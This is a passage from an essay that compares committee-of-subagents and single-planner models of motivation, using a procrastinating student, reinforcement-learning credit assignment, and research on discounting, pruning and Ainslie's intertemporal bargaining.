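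A mind might have egocentric parts, despite the trouble they cause, because their values are easier to learn. In another experiment, Laroche and colleagues trained neural networks on 1,000 examples from a small grid with five fruits. The planner's true values would have led to much better routes than the egocentric totals, but the networks learned the egocentric totals more easily, and more easily still when they estimated each part's value separately. Each egocentric part assumes it will be in charge, so its value can be estimated without working out the order in which the creature will collect the fruits. The advantage tended to disappear as γ approached 1, because of the deadlocks.

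### Other rules for the arbitrator

All of these committees add up their bids. A winner-take-all arbitrator, which follows the highest single bid, ends the student's deadlock immediately. Esteem bids 1 for the conference, comfort bids 1 for the sea, and neither bids more than 0.9 for waiting, so a coin toss decides between the conference and the sea.

But a winner-take-all committee passes over compromises. Suppose the student could also go to a conference at a seaside resort, worth 0.8 to each part. A planner chooses the conference because its total value is 1.6. Under winner-take-all the student never goes, because a bid of 0.8 loses to a bid of 1. The committee and the planner therefore choose differently even if every part predicts its future perfectly.

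The arbitrator's rule of minimising the largest loss, which earlier sent the student to the café, does not help with the form. If the parts are egocentric, each loses only 0.1 when she waits instead of making its favourite trip, but loses 1 when she makes the other part's favourite trip. She therefore waits, and would do so at any γ above zero.

One could go on trying rules in the hope of finding one without such faults. According to Simpkins and Isbell, Bhat, Isbell and Mateas showed in 2006 that this is hopeless if one asks for too much. They treated the parts of a learner as voters and applied a famous result by the economist Kenneth Arrow about the limits of voting rules. With three or more actions to choose from, no arbitrator can have all of these properties:

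- It works for any set of parts.
- If every part prefers the same action, it picks that action.
- Its choice between two actions doesn't depend on whether a third is available.
- Its choice stays the same if one part's values are all multiplied by the same number.
- No part gets its way every time.

The student's free evening shows two of these properties failing. When the arbitrator adds up the bids, the desk beats the series 3 to 2. If comfort reported the same feelings in units half the size, its bids would double to −2, 10 and 2, and the series would win 7 to 2. The rule that minimises the largest loss fails in another way. It picks the café when the series is available, but picks the desk when the internet is down and only the desk and the café remain, although nothing about either has changed.

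Engineers have good reason to want an arbitrator that ignores units, since they may combine parts that different people wrote. But the parts of a brain develop together, and evolution or learning could give their signals a common scale. Without the requirement about units, adding up the bids satisfies the other four, so the result doesn't rule out a committee in the brain. Anyone who proposes one should still explain where the exchange rate between comfort and esteem comes from. A single planner needs the same exchange rate to weigh its evaluation signals, so the difficulty doesn't favour either model.

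Simpkins and Isbell tested how much the units of reward matter. Their rabbit had a food part and a wolf part, each with its own rewards, and an arbitrator that added up the values. When they multiplied the wolf part's rewards by ten, the rabbit settled at a clearly lower score. They then tried an arbitrator that learned from a separate reward which part to put in charge. It learned to choose the wolf part when the wolf was near and the food part otherwise, and changing the units did not affect it.

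The comparison favored the new arbitrator, because its reward was the same score used to judge the rabbit. Giving an arbitrator its own overall reward also weakens the committee model, because it reintroduces a single measure of how well things are going and makes the parts more like advisers to one decision-maker.

### A committee in which everyone has a veto

Some committees don't need a common unit because they never trade one member's gain against another's loss. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes a committee that makes a change only if no member objects. Suppose the student can rent either a warm room in the suburbs or a draughty one at a prestigious address in town. Comfort vetoes leaving the warm room and esteem vetoes leaving the prestigious address, so she keeps whichever room she already has.

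Her preferences are *incomplete*, meaning that for some pairs of options, such as these rooms, she neither prefers one to the other nor is willing to swap them freely. If she were indifferent between the rooms, she would swap for any small improvement, such as new curtains, but the comfort subagent objects to the draughty room with or without them. No single scale of value can describe such preferences. They aren't foolish, though, because nobody can lead her through a series of trades that leaves her worse off than when she started.

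Wentworth argues that a unanimous committee can represent any preferences that contain no circles. Each member has its own ranking, and one option counts as better than another only if every member ranks it at least as high. Two members are enough to represent the student's preferences about rooms. More complicated preferences may need more members, but a finite committee is enough when the number of options is finite.

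Such a committee can also describe choices that depend on how a person reached their present position. In Wentworth's example, someone prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. Financial markets behave similarly, because past trades determine which traders are now rich, and this affects the market's later choices. A mind could have a similar hidden variable, such as the influence each part has gained from past successes. Wentworth hypothesises that human behaviour approximates a committee's choices in most situations, partly because it depends so heavily on the past.

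That is a claim about which descriptions fit, and it doesn't establish that anything in the brain corresponds to the members. The members also have fixed rankings and learn nothing, so they lack the separate credit that a subagent needs. A planner with a fixed penalty for any change would also keep the student in her present room. We could distinguish this planner from the committee by making the other room's address more prestigious. At some point the gain in esteem would outweigh the penalty and the loss of warmth, and the planner would choose the other room. The committee would still keep her where she is, because comfort would veto the move however prestigious the address became.

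Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and a co-author argue that the members of such a committee could all do better by giving up some of their vetoes. They imagine two friends, David and John, who share a pizza and from time to time get the chance to swap it for another. These are the values that they give to three of the toppings:

| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
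| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap of mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes any swap of anchovy for pepperoni. They can be left with mushroom even though those two swaps would have brought them pepperoni.

So they sign a contract beforehand. John gives up his first veto and David gives up his second. This could still be unfair if one of the offers came more often, so the contract uses chance. Suppose that over many pizzas they would get 20 offers to switch from mushroom to anchovy and 40 to switch from anchovy to pepperoni. John accepts all 20 of his, and David accepts each of his 40 with probability one half. On average, they take 20 anchovy pizzas and trade away 20, so the net effect is to swap 20 mushroom pizzas for pepperoni. John and David each gain 20 units over the whole period.

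After signing, the pair behave as if they had one complete ranking, with pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. *Why Not Subagents?* concludes that subagents have an incentive to keep making such contracts until the whole committee pursues a single scale of value. If the argument is right, a committee with vetoes will tend to come to choose like a planner.

The essay presents this as a sketch and names several gaps. It requires David and John to expect the same offers and to care about the future when they sign, although they ignore it when they trade. The essay suggests this combination makes sense if something else, such as evolution, sets their preferences in advance.

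In the discussion under *Why Not Subagents?*, Elliott Thornley objected that the friends don't need a contract if they look ahead. They can follow a rule he calls Caprice, under which they avoid any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good for both and better for one. If they know a pepperoni offer will follow, they accept the anchovy now and swap it later. Their preferences stay incomplete, and they still end up with pepperoni.

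Wentworth replied that the friends usually won't know which offers are coming. Thornley answered that they can use probabilities and treat the anchovy as a chance of getting pepperoni. He argued that if they don't suspect better offers might come, they will never notice a loss and so will have no reason to change. But he conceded that friends who follow his rule have no reason to resist completing their preferences, even though they have no reason to complete them either, and that he hadn't yet solved this problem.

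Both sides of this exchange assume that the committee's members can foresee offers and compare policies, or that a designer does this for them. A comfort subagent that has learned only from comfort can't negotiate with the esteem subagent over future evenings. If the student's subagents are this simple, they could lose their vetoes only if evolution or her own learning changed how the arbitrator treats them.

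## How short-sighted credit assignment undermines a long-term plan

Even if only one interest is at stake, with no deadlock or veto among her parts, the student can leave her thesis unwritten in at least four ways, which all look the same from outside. With *steep discounting*, she foresees the degree, but it counts for too little because it is a month away. With *slow credit*, she has learned that work sessions are unpleasant, but the credit for finishing hasn't yet reached the early sessions. With *misplaced credit*, a good outcome strengthens the wrong thought or habit. With *truncated search*, she plans ahead but stops before she gets to the degree.

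### A degree that is too far away

Say that the first of the 30 sessions is tonight, on day 0, the last is on day 29, and the 60 units of benefit arrive on day 30. Tonight the whole plan is worth

V = 60γ³⁰ − (1 + γ + γ² + … + γ²⁹)

The result depends heavily on the discount factor (figures rounded to whole units):

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.96 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 3 | 18 | 44 | 60 |
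| Thirty sessions | −10 | −18 | −26 | −30 |
| Whole plan | −7 | 0 | 18 | 30 |

Over 30 days, a γ of 0.9 leaves only 4 per cent of the degree's value, while a γ of 0.99 leaves 74 per cent. The discomfort starts tonight, so it shrinks much less.

The rest of the plan gains value as she completes sessions. At γ = 0.9, it becomes worth doing once 18 sessions remain. If her supervisor sat beside her for the first 12 sessions, she would finish the thesis without further help.

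Steep discounting at a constant rate explains why a student would decide not to write her thesis, but not why she would keep putting it off. If starting tonight is worth V, starting tomorrow is worth γ × V. When V is positive, starting tonight is better than starting tomorrow, and when V is negative, never starting is better than either. So a student with a constant γ either starts now or doesn't intend to start. The student on the sofa, however, says that the thesis is worth writing and that she will begin tomorrow. She might discount *hyperbolically*, at a rate that falls with delay, so that her preferences reverse as a reward comes near. She might also discount effort and reward at different rates.

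### Why tomorrow looks easier

Le Bouc and Pessiglione (2022), in *A neuro-computational account of procrastination behavior*, develop the idea of two rates. They value a task done after a delay of d days at

V(d) = R/(1 + k_R·d) − E/(1 + k_E·d)

where R is the reward, E is the cost of the effort, and k_R and k_E are the rates at which the person discounts them. Suppose a form brings the student 10 euros and costs her effort that she would do for 8. If she discounts the effort ten times as steeply as the reward, at 0.2 against 0.02, the form looks like this:

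| | Reward | Effort | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Tomorrow | 9.8 | 6.7 | 3.1 |
| In 13 days | 7.9 | 2.2 | 5.7 |
| In 30 days | 6.3 | 1.1 | 5.1 |

If she chose a date once and kept to it, she would fill in the form on day 13. But once day 13 is "today", filling it in then is worth only 2, and later days look better again. If she decides afresh every day, she postpones the form until the deadline.

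Le Bouc and Pessiglione call these the static and dynamic models. In their dynamic model, each daily choice is also partly random, so a person may act early by chance. The probability that she acts rises as the deadline approaches. Without a deadline, it hardly rises, and she may never do the task.

To test this, they first asked adults to judge fair exchanges, such as how many sit-ups they would trade for 5 euros. The participants then chose between a smaller amount of something sooner and a larger amount later. In a pilot with 8 people, each effort had a fixed date, and participants, if anything, tended to prefer doing it sooner. In the main experiment, with 43 people, the dates became deadlines, and participants preferred to put efforts off. On average, they discounted effort more steeply than reward.

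Afterwards the researchers sent the same 43 people home with ten administrative forms, such as a passport renewal, to return within 30 days. The researchers told them they wouldn't be paid for taking part if they missed the deadline, but in the end paid everybody. People who discounted effort more steeply took longer to return the forms, with a correlation of 0.35. They also more often chose "tomorrow" in a laboratory task that offered an effort and its reward either now or the next day. How steeply people discounted rewards or punishments didn't predict either behavior. Among the 27 people whose brains the researchers had scanned while they chose, procrastination also correlated with how strongly the delay of an effort affected activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region that responded to both costs and benefits.

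The dynamic model fitted the delays better than the static one, but its predictions correlated with them at only 0.29. The analysis of delays excluded six people who never returned the forms, although the model predicts that everyone will finish by the deadline. Some participants may have forgotten the forms. Le Bouc and Pessiglione assume that everyone makes one decision a day, and they say the study needs repeating with more people.

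In a rival theory, people discount reward more steeply than effort. According to *Frontostriatal Functional Connectivity Underlies the Association between Punishment Sensitivity and Procrastination*, which builds its hypotheses on that theory, people procrastinate when the unpleasantness of a task now outweighs its discounted benefit, as it does for the student at γ = 0.9. The form experiment hardly tests this theory, because the researchers promised payment as soon as the forms came back, whereas the benefit of a thesis arrives long after most of the effort. I suspect both theories describe something real. Steep discounting of reward could make the student doubt that the thesis is worth it, and steep discounting of effort could make her put off even a thesis she is sure about.

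### Thirty theses to learn from

Discounting affects how much the student cares about a degree she can foresee. A purely model-free student doesn't foresee the degree, and her learned estimates can mislead her even if she is perfectly patient.

In this example, γ is 1, every estimate starts at zero, and she corrects each error in full. For simplicity, the degree arrives with the last session, which then brings −1 + 60 = 59. Somebody forces her to write one thesis after another.

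On the first thesis, she estimates the value of the last session at 59 and each of the others at −1, because all she experiences in those is discomfort. On the second thesis, the estimate for session 29 rises to 58, because it leads to a session she now values at 59. Session 1 leads only to another session valued at −1, so its estimate falls to −2. It keeps falling by one with each thesis until it reaches −29. On the thirtieth thesis, the credit reaches session 1, and its estimate jumps to 30, the true surplus.

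So for 29 theses, experience makes her more reluctant to start another, even though each one was worth writing. On her own, she wouldn't start the second.

*Eligibility traces* speed this up. A trace is a fading record of the situations a learner has recently been in. At each step, she multiplies every trace by γλ, where λ is a number between 0 and 1, and adds 1 to the trace of the present situation. When a prediction error occurs, she corrects all her estimates at once, each in proportion to its trace:

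change in V(s) = α × δ × e(s)

Here e(s) is the trace of situation s, δ is the prediction error and α is the share of the error that she corrects. At λ = 0 she corrects only the latest estimate, as before. At λ = 1 the traces fade only through γ. *Chapter 14 Eligibility Traces*, from an online textbook, describes traces as a bridge between one-step learning and methods that wait until the end to learn from the full sequence of rewards.

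If the student makes her corrections at the end of each thesis, her estimate for the first session develops like this:

| | No trace (λ = 0) | Fading trace (λ = 0.9) | Full trace (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one thesis | −1 | −6.8 | 30 |
| After two theses | −2 | −5.8 | 30 |
| After three theses | −3 | 2.5 | 30 |
| After 29 theses | −29 | 30 | 30 |
| After 30 theses | 30 | 30 | 30 |

With the fading trace, starting looks worthwhile after three theses. The first result is still discouraging, close to the −7 that the planner got with γ = 0.9. On a first attempt, a fading trace weakens distant rewards just as a discount factor does. Repetition corrects the trace's mistake, but experience does not change what a steep discounter prefers.

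With the full trace, she learns the right answer from a single thesis, but everything else she did that month, including tidying her pens, gets the same credit. She would need to write many theses to find out that tidying made no difference. Even with the full trace, she has to finish one thesis before she learns that finishing is worthwhile, and the trace has to last a month.

### A trace in the brain that lasts about two seconds

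Traces in the brain seem much shorter. In *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity*, Yagishita, Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues (2014) studied when dopamine strengthens connections in the striatum, part of the basal ganglia. Dopamine neurons fire in bursts after an unexpected reward, so a burst can serve as a positive prediction error.

In slices of mouse brain, the researchers used one laser to release the signalling chemical glutamate at single *dendritic spines*, the tiny bumps where a nerve cell receives signals, and made the cell fire immediately afterwards. They used a second laser to make nearby fibres release dopamine. According to Yagishita's doctoral thesis of the same title, the dopamine came 1 second before the start of the spine's stimulation, at the same moment, or 0.3, 0.6, 1, 2 or 5 seconds later.

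The stimulated spines grew most when dopamine followed after 0.6 seconds. With delays of 0.6 and 1 second, they grew clearly more than they did without dopamine, and the effect faded within a few seconds. Dopamine that came before the stimulation or at the same time did not have this effect. The researchers put the window at 0.3 to 2 seconds. When they stimulated the incoming fibres electrically instead, the connection grew stronger with a dopamine delay of 0.6 seconds, but not with a delay of 0 or 2 seconds.

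This looks very much like an eligibility trace, since activity marks the spine and dopamine then strengthens it if it is still marked. Urakubo, Yagishita and colleagues (2020), in *Signaling models for dopamine-dependent temporal contiguity in striatal synaptic plasticity*, simulated the underlying chemistry. In their model, the cell's activity primes an enzyme after a lag of about 0.3 seconds, and the priming then fades with a time constant of about 2 seconds. Dopamine has an effect only while the enzyme is primed. Because they set both times themselves, the model shows that the enzyme could produce the window but doesn't independently confirm its length. If the priming fades at that rate, less than 1 per cent of it is left after ten seconds.

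Brain slices can't show everything a living brain does to bridge a delay, but the window roughly matches results from behavioural experiments. According to the thesis, earlier studies found that natural rewards strengthened what an animal had just done if they came within 4 seconds, and that direct stimulation of the reward circuit worked best within 1 second. A window of seconds can't connect a session on day 0 with a degree on day 30. Some other mechanism has to assign credit to the early sessions, such as a chain of learned values, or a memory of those sessions that returns with the reward and is active when the dopamine arrives.

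### Credit for the wrong thought

Byrnes similarly suggests that a prediction error mainly changes the value of whichever thought became active about half a second earlier, and perhaps, to a lesser degree, of whatever else the person was thinking about. He says he is unsure of the details.

Suppose the student has worked on her chapter every morning for three weeks, and her supervisor sends an email praising it. She saw the new message just before she felt the pleasure, so checking email gets most of the credit, and she does it more often. The morning routine that produced the chapter gets little or no credit.

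Repetition may not correct this. Once a new message from the supervisor reliably predicts praise, the praise no longer surprises her, so there is no prediction error left to credit to anything else. Psychologists call this effect *blocking*. Byrnes uses it to explain why learning some neuroscience doesn't make people crave the brain signals that sweets produce. They learned as children that eating sweets feels good, and that thought already predicts the reward. For the student, the first good predictor was the email. The routine can still gain value indirectly if she notices that mornings at the desk lead to such emails, but the credit then has to pass from the praise to the email and from the email to the routine.

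A related dispute is whether the brain can credit strategies at all. In an online discussion of how rewards shape human goals, a critic read one account as implying that the brain can't tell which high-level goal produced an action, and so credits only thoughts directly connected with the action. He found this plausible for people. The person he was criticising denied meaning this and asked him how better credit assignment would work.

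Another participant answered with an invented case in which one strategy is to take a pleasant drug alone and another is to text a friend. If both strategies reliably get credit, the one that feels better wins. But suppose the brain often fails to register credit for solitary pleasures. With my numbers, if the drug brings 10 units of pleasure a day but gets credit only one day in three, it collects 100 units of credit in a month. Texting the friend brings 6 units a day and gets credit every day, so it collects 180. Here faulty credit leaves the person better off in the long run. The case isn't evidence about how brains work, but it shows that a strategy can fail to catch on for reasons unrelated to how good it is.

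Crediting whole strategies is also difficult, because the learner has to decide when to judge them. *The Credit Assignment Problem* describes a learner proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that changes its strategy and later compares its average reward since the change with its lifetime average. If the recent average is lower, it undoes the change. Demski compares this to getting amnesia after a rough period. Suppose the student's evenings used to average 0. If she judges her new work schedule after a week, it has averaged −1 a day, so she drops it. If she judges it on day 30, it has averaged (60 − 30)/30 = 1 a day, so she keeps it. Schmidhuber's learner can learn how long to wait, but only if good strategies bring rewards reliably enough to be kept until then.

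A model of the world helps assign credit to the right cause. In Demski's example, a company with low profits can work out whether poor sales or high production costs are to blame, and can ignore a bad year caused by the economy. The student could disregard a lukewarm comment if she knows her supervisor had the flu when he wrote it. But the model has to contain the true cause. If she wrongly believes she writes best at midnight, she will credit midnight for the praised chapter and plan to write then.

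### A search that stops at the first bad patch

A planner who has never finished a thesis can still see that work sessions lead to a degree, but only if she thinks that far ahead. If she can work or rest on each of 30 evenings, there are more than a billion sequences to compare. She has to ignore most of them, as a chess player does, and her choice of plan depends on which ones she ignores.

*Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) studied how people plan a sequence of moves. Forty-six volunteers used two keys to move between six boxes on a screen. Each move won or lost a fixed amount, and the volunteers had to find the most profitable sequence of two to eight moves. On half the trials, they had to choose the whole sequence before making the first move. The largest gain was 140, and the largest loss was 70, 100 or 140, depending on the group.

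In the group with losses of 140, an equally good route always avoided the large loss, so people lost nothing by ignoring whatever lay behind it. In the other groups, the best route sometimes led through a large loss to an even larger gain, but people still ignored what lay behind the loss, which cost them money. A statistical model in which people looked all the way ahead predicted 77 per cent of choices. The best model predicted 91 per cent. In it, people could stop looking ahead at any point, with a separate probability of stopping after a large loss, and were attracted to boxes that had paid well in the past.

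Forty of the 46 participants had a higher estimated probability of stopping after a large loss than elsewhere. That probability didn't differ reliably between the groups, even though stopping was harmful in all but one of them. Huys and colleagues conclude that stopping is a reflex, which they call *Pavlovian pruning*.

The obvious alternative is that people simply hate losses. If p is the probability of stopping after a loss of 70 that leads to a gain of 140, the route looks on average as if it were worth

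−70 + (1 − p) × 140

With p = 0.6, this comes to −14, although the route actually gains 70. Someone who saw the gain but gave the loss more than twice as much weight would also reject the route. Participants weighed the largest losses about 1.4 times as heavily as equal gains, but Huys and colleagues still found evidence of pruning after accounting for this.

Despite this reflex, people accepted a large loss at the start of a short sequence if a bigger gain lay behind it, but they often avoided the same step deeper in a longer one. None of them was clinically depressed, but those with more signs of low mood were more likely to stop at large losses. Huys and colleagues suspect that the brain chemical serotonin is involved. *A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals*, a later study, couldn't check that explanation because it included no neurochemical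 measures.

In the student's plan, the bad patch might be session 10, when the table doesn't add up. If she always stops there when she thinks through the plan, she counts ten unpleasant evenings and no degree. She may know that a thesis leads to a degree and still not have this in mind when she decides.

Her search can also stop before it reaches the degree even if there is no bad patch on the way. Suppose she has a one-in-ten chance of losing her train of thought after each imagined day. She then reaches the degree in only 4 per cent of her attempts, and the plan looks worth −7 on average. Discounting at γ = 0.9 gives the same figure, so we can't tell from her choice tonight whether she is discounting or her search is stopping early. But search depends on the number of steps, so if she learns to think "write the thesis, then graduate" as a single step, she can reach the degree without imagining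 thirty evenings one by one. This doesn't help if she discounts steeply, because discounting depends on the number of days and the degree is still thirty days away.

### Which minds are prone to which failure

Whether a mind looks ahead matters more here than whether it is a committee:

| | Steep discounting | Slow credit | Misplaced credit | Truncated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single learner without a model | Possible | Yes | Possible | No, it doesn't search |
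| Single planner with a model | Possible | No | Possible | Possible |
| Committee without models | Possible, at a different rate for each part | Yes | Possible within each part | No, it doesn't search |
| Committee that looks ahead | Possible, at a different rate for each part | No | Possible within each part | Possible |

A planner avoids slow credit assignment because she knows on day 0 that thirty sessions lead to a degree. With γ = 1, she calculates a value of 30 immediately, before she has written a thesis. But knowing what leads to what doesn't make her more patient, so a low γ reduces the degree's value as much for her as for someone without that knowledge. Her knowledge also doesn't ensure that she credits the true cause of the praise. She can also fail by cutting her search short, which can't happen to a mind that doesn't search.

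Splitting the model-free student into a committee doesn't speed up her learning. Comfort's estimate for the first session falls by 1 with each thesis, starting with the first, because of the discomfort. Esteem's estimate for that session stays at zero until the thirtieth thesis, when it jumps to 60. The two estimates add up to the single learner's at every stage. Assigning credit separately doesn't prevent mistakes either, since esteem can still credit the email instead of the morning routine.

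A committee and a planner may differ more in where they stop searching. In Byrnes's model, a strongly negative verdict removes a thought, so a very unpleasant session could end the train of thought before it reaches the degree. An esteem subagent that looked ahead on its own wouldn't stop there, because the table that doesn't add up reduces comfort, not esteem. It could follow the plan to the end and bid for the desk. The experiment by Huys and colleagues can't distinguish these possibilities, because all its gains and losses were of the same kind. A version in which people had to accept a mild electric shock to reach a large sum of money would come closer.

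## Preferences that reverse as a reward comes near

George Ainslie explains why the student always means to start her thesis tomorrow by a discount curve that is steep for the near future and shallow for the distant future. Ainslie (2013), in *Intertemporal bargaining in addiction*, writes the present value of a reward as

V = A/(1 + kD)

where A is what the reward would be worth immediately, D is the delay, and k is the person's impatience. The curve is a hyperbola, so economists and psychologists call this *hyperbolic discounting*. With k = 1 per day, the first day of delay halves a reward's value, whereas the hundredth day takes off only about 1 per cent of what is left. A constant discount factor would take off the same percentage on both days.

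Suppose that every fifth evening a friend invites the student out, which would be worth 50 units to her immediately. If she stays in and finishes some pages, her supervisor's praise a day and a half later is worth 100. This is how the options look to her under each kind of discounting:

| | Going out | Staying in |
|---|---|---|
| **Hyperbolic, k = 1** | | |
| Two days ahead | 16.7 | 22.2 |
| When the friend calls | 50 | 40 |
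| Four evenings chosen together | 66.0 | 67.0 |
| **Constant, γ = 0.6** | | |
| Two days ahead | 18.0 | 16.7 |
| When the friend calls | 50 | 46.5 |
| Four evenings chosen together | 54.2 | 50.4 |

Two days ahead, the hyperbolic student plans to stay in, because 100/(1 + 3.5) is more than 50/(1 + 2). Half a day before the evening, both options are worth 33.3, and after that going out looks better, although she has learned nothing new about the party or the praise. Picoeconomics, Ainslie's website, compares this to walking towards a short building with a taller one behind it. The taller building stands out from far away, but the short one hides it from close up.

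The third row shows what Ainslie calls *bundling*. If the student has to make a single choice for this evening and the next three, she prefers to stay in. Going out has a big advantage on the first evening. On each later evening, both rewards are far enough away that staying in, which brings the larger one, has a smaller advantage. Over four evenings these smaller advantages add up to just enough to change her choice, though three evenings would be too few.

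Bundling can't change anything under a constant discount factor. Each evening is five days after the one before, so both of its rewards shrink by the same factor, γ⁵. The totals are

going out: 50 × (1 + γ⁵ + γ¹⁰ + γ¹⁵)

staying in: 100γ¹·⁵ × (1 + γ⁵ + γ¹⁰ + γ¹⁵)

The brackets are identical, so the option with the higher value on one evening also has the higher value over any number of evenings. Waiting can't reverse the choice either, because each day multiplies both values by the same number.

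### Pigeons that bind themselves

The hyperbola came from research on pigeons. Ainslie (2015) recounts how birds with two keys to peck for grain divided their pecks in inverse proportion to the delays before the grain arrived. In a later experiment described in Picoeconomics, pigeons chose between a smaller amount of food and a larger amount that came four seconds after it. They took the smaller amount when it was available immediately, but shifted to the larger one as the experimenters lengthened the delay before both towards 12 seconds.

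People give similar answers about money. Scott-Kakures, reviewing Ainslie's *Breakdown of Will*, quotes a question that Ainslie asks audiences. More than half usually say they would rather have $100 now than $200 in three years, but almost everyone prefers $200 in nine years to $100 in six. The formula predicts the first answer for any k above a third per year, and the second for any k. But the audience gives both answers at one sitting, so the question doesn't test whether anyone's preference changes as six years go by.

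The evidence is less consistent for adults than for pigeons. People didn't show the reversal when experimenters paid them small sums during a laboratory session, though they did when the reward was relief from a loud noise. In *Willpower with and without effort*, Ainslie (2021) accepts that the choices of about half the adults in some financial studies fit a constant discount rate better than a hyperbola. He thinks these adults started out as hyperbolic discounters and learned to compensate. This is plausible, since children and animals discount hyperbolically, but it makes the theory harder to refute. Even someone who always chooses consistently can count as a hyperbolic discounter with good self-control.

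If a preference is going to reverse, removing the tempting option beforehand can help. In *Impulse Control in Pigeons*, published in 1974, Ainslie offered ten pigeons a small amount of food immediately for pecking a key, or a larger amount a little later for leaving it alone. Most pecked on more than 95 per cent of trials. He then gave them an earlier key whose only effect was to stop the tempting option from becoming available. Three of the ten pecked this key consistently, but not when it had no such effect. According to *Picoeconomics*, rats similarly accept a small electric shock to prevent a larger one later, but only if they choose some time before the small shock.

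When the earlier key lit up, both amounts of food were still some way off, so the pigeons valued the larger one more and pecked the key that led to it. They presumably did this without knowing that they were impulsive. A person who gives away her food before a hunger strike, or sets herself a deadline, may well be planning against her later wishes. But simple learning can produce the same kind of act, so self-binding alone is weak evidence that one part of the mind is planning against another.

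### Interests that live on reward

Ainslie uses the word *interest* for the mental processes that a person has learned because they obtain a particular reward, rather than for a kind of outcome, much as people speak of the coal interest in an economy. The student's interest in going out might include a vivid memory of the last party, a habit of checking her phone at seven, and the argument that she writes better after a break. Such processes last only as long as they bring the reward.

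An interest can be long-term compared with one rival and short-term compared with another. Ainslie's example is a person tempted to play an ill-advised practical joke. For the person to play it, the interest in the joke must outweigh not only wiser choices but also the urge to give the joke away too soon. Ainslie therefore rejects the common division of the mind into an impulsive system and a reflective one.

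Interests resemble subagents, since each is organised around its own reward and consists of whatever has worked to obtain it. But Ainslie also holds that they all compete on a single scale of reward. Picoeconomics argues that a person has only one set of limbs and one limited channel of attention, so whatever settles the competition is in effect a single reward centre. Byrnes used nearly the same argument for his single planner. It has the same gap here, because interests compared on one scale could still learn from separate rewards.

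### A bargain with later selves

Bundling would solve the student's problem if somebody forced her to choose for all four evenings at once. Nobody does, and tonight she can also plan to go out now and stay in on the other three evenings. These are the values of her possible plans:

| Tonight | The next three evenings | Value tonight |
|---|---|---|
| Go out | Stay in | 77 |
| Stay in | Stay in | 67 |
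| Go out | Go out | 66 |
| Stay in | Go out | 56 |

Going out "just this once" is the best plan tonight, and it will be the best plan again in five days. The table has the structure of a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Going out tonight is worth 10 units more than staying in, whatever the student does later. But if she reasons like this every time, she gets 66 units instead of the 67 she would get by staying in each time.

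Ainslie thinks people escape these reversals by treating the present choice as a test case. If the student goes out tonight, she has less reason to believe that she will stay in next time. So going out puts all the later praise she expects at risk, as well as tonight's. Ainslie calls this *intertemporal bargaining* and the intentions it protects *resolve*. It requires only that a person predict her own behaviour from what she sees herself do, without any special faculty of will.

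Seen from tonight, the next three evenings are worth 27 units if she stays in and 16 if she goes out, so she has 11 units at stake, against the 10 she would gain by going out tonight. If she will either stay in on all three later evenings or go out on all three, she should stay in tonight only if going out would lower her predicted chance of staying in later by about 90 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from one party. With ten evenings instead of four, the stake is almost 20 units, and a fall of just over 50 points is enough. Resolve should therefore be stronger when a person sees a choice as one of a long series.

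Ainslie retells a thought experiment by John Monterosso that makes the same point without numbers. A smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette. If an angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow whatever she does now, she might as well smoke. The same is true if the angel tells her that she will never smoke again after today, because this cigarette is then harmless. Refusing is worthwhile only if her future smoking is still undecided and smoking now affects what she can expect of herself.

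The theory explains why excuses matter. The smoker can have a cigarette on her birthday without losing faith in her rule, because it doesn't predict that she'll have one on Wednesday. This works only if she doesn't find too many such occasions. Ainslie applies the same idea to a story by the economist Richard Thaler, who had won $300 in a football lottery and wanted to celebrate with it rather than invest it for $20 a year. He wouldn't have treated $300 of his salary that way. Ainslie thinks this is because spending a one-off windfall sets no precedent for other money.

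It also explains why recovering alcoholics and dieters often lose control completely after a single lapse. In an experiment that Ainslie cites, volunteers with a drinking problem craved more alcohol if they believed their punch contained some, but the alcohol itself did not increase their craving. This fits a sudden loss of confidence better than a chemical trigger. But it doesn't establish that the drinkers had been bargaining with their future selves, since the belief could also have raised their craving by reminding them of past drinking.

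More direct evidence is limited. Telling people that their present choice may predict their later ones makes them choose larger, later rewards more often, though less often than when their first choice binds them for the whole series. Ainslie concedes that bundling hasn't had dramatic effects in people, which he attributes to short series and small rewards. In another study, 200 adults did long, boring tasks a week apart. Before each task, they said how much they intended to do and how much they thought they would do. They showed little awareness that they could use the first session to predict anything about the second. Ainslie responds that nobody had asked them to control themselves, so they probably didn't regard their stated intentions as resolutions.

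### A committee that differs in patience

Ainslie treats hyperbolic discounting as a basic property of reward, but it can also arise from a committee whose members each discount at a constant rate and never reverse a preference.

Suppose the student has two parts that value both the party and the praise, but a patient part has γ = 0.8 and an impatient part has γ = 0.2. The arbitrator adds up their bids:

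| | Patient part | Impatient part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two days ahead** | | | |
| Going out | 32.0 | 2.0 | 34.0 |
| Staying in | 45.8 | 0.4 | 46.2 |
| **When the friend calls** | | | |
| Going out | 50.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 |
| Staying in | 71.6 | 8.9 | 80.5 |

The patient part always prefers to stay in, and the impatient part always prefers to go out. Two days before the party, the impatient part hardly cares about either reward, so the patient part decides. When the party is near, the impatient part cares enough to outweigh the patient part, and the combined preference switches to going out.

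With enough members the sum becomes exactly hyperbolic. Imagine one member for every discount factor from 0 to 1, all with equal weight. The average weight they give to a reward D days away is

∫₀¹ γᴰ dγ = 1/(1 + D)

which is Ainslie's formula with k = 1. Ten members with discount factors of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 already come very close. For a reward two days away, their average is 0.3325, against 0.3333 on the hyperbola. A smaller k requires more weight on the patient members. For k = 0.1, the weights have to be proportional to γ⁹.

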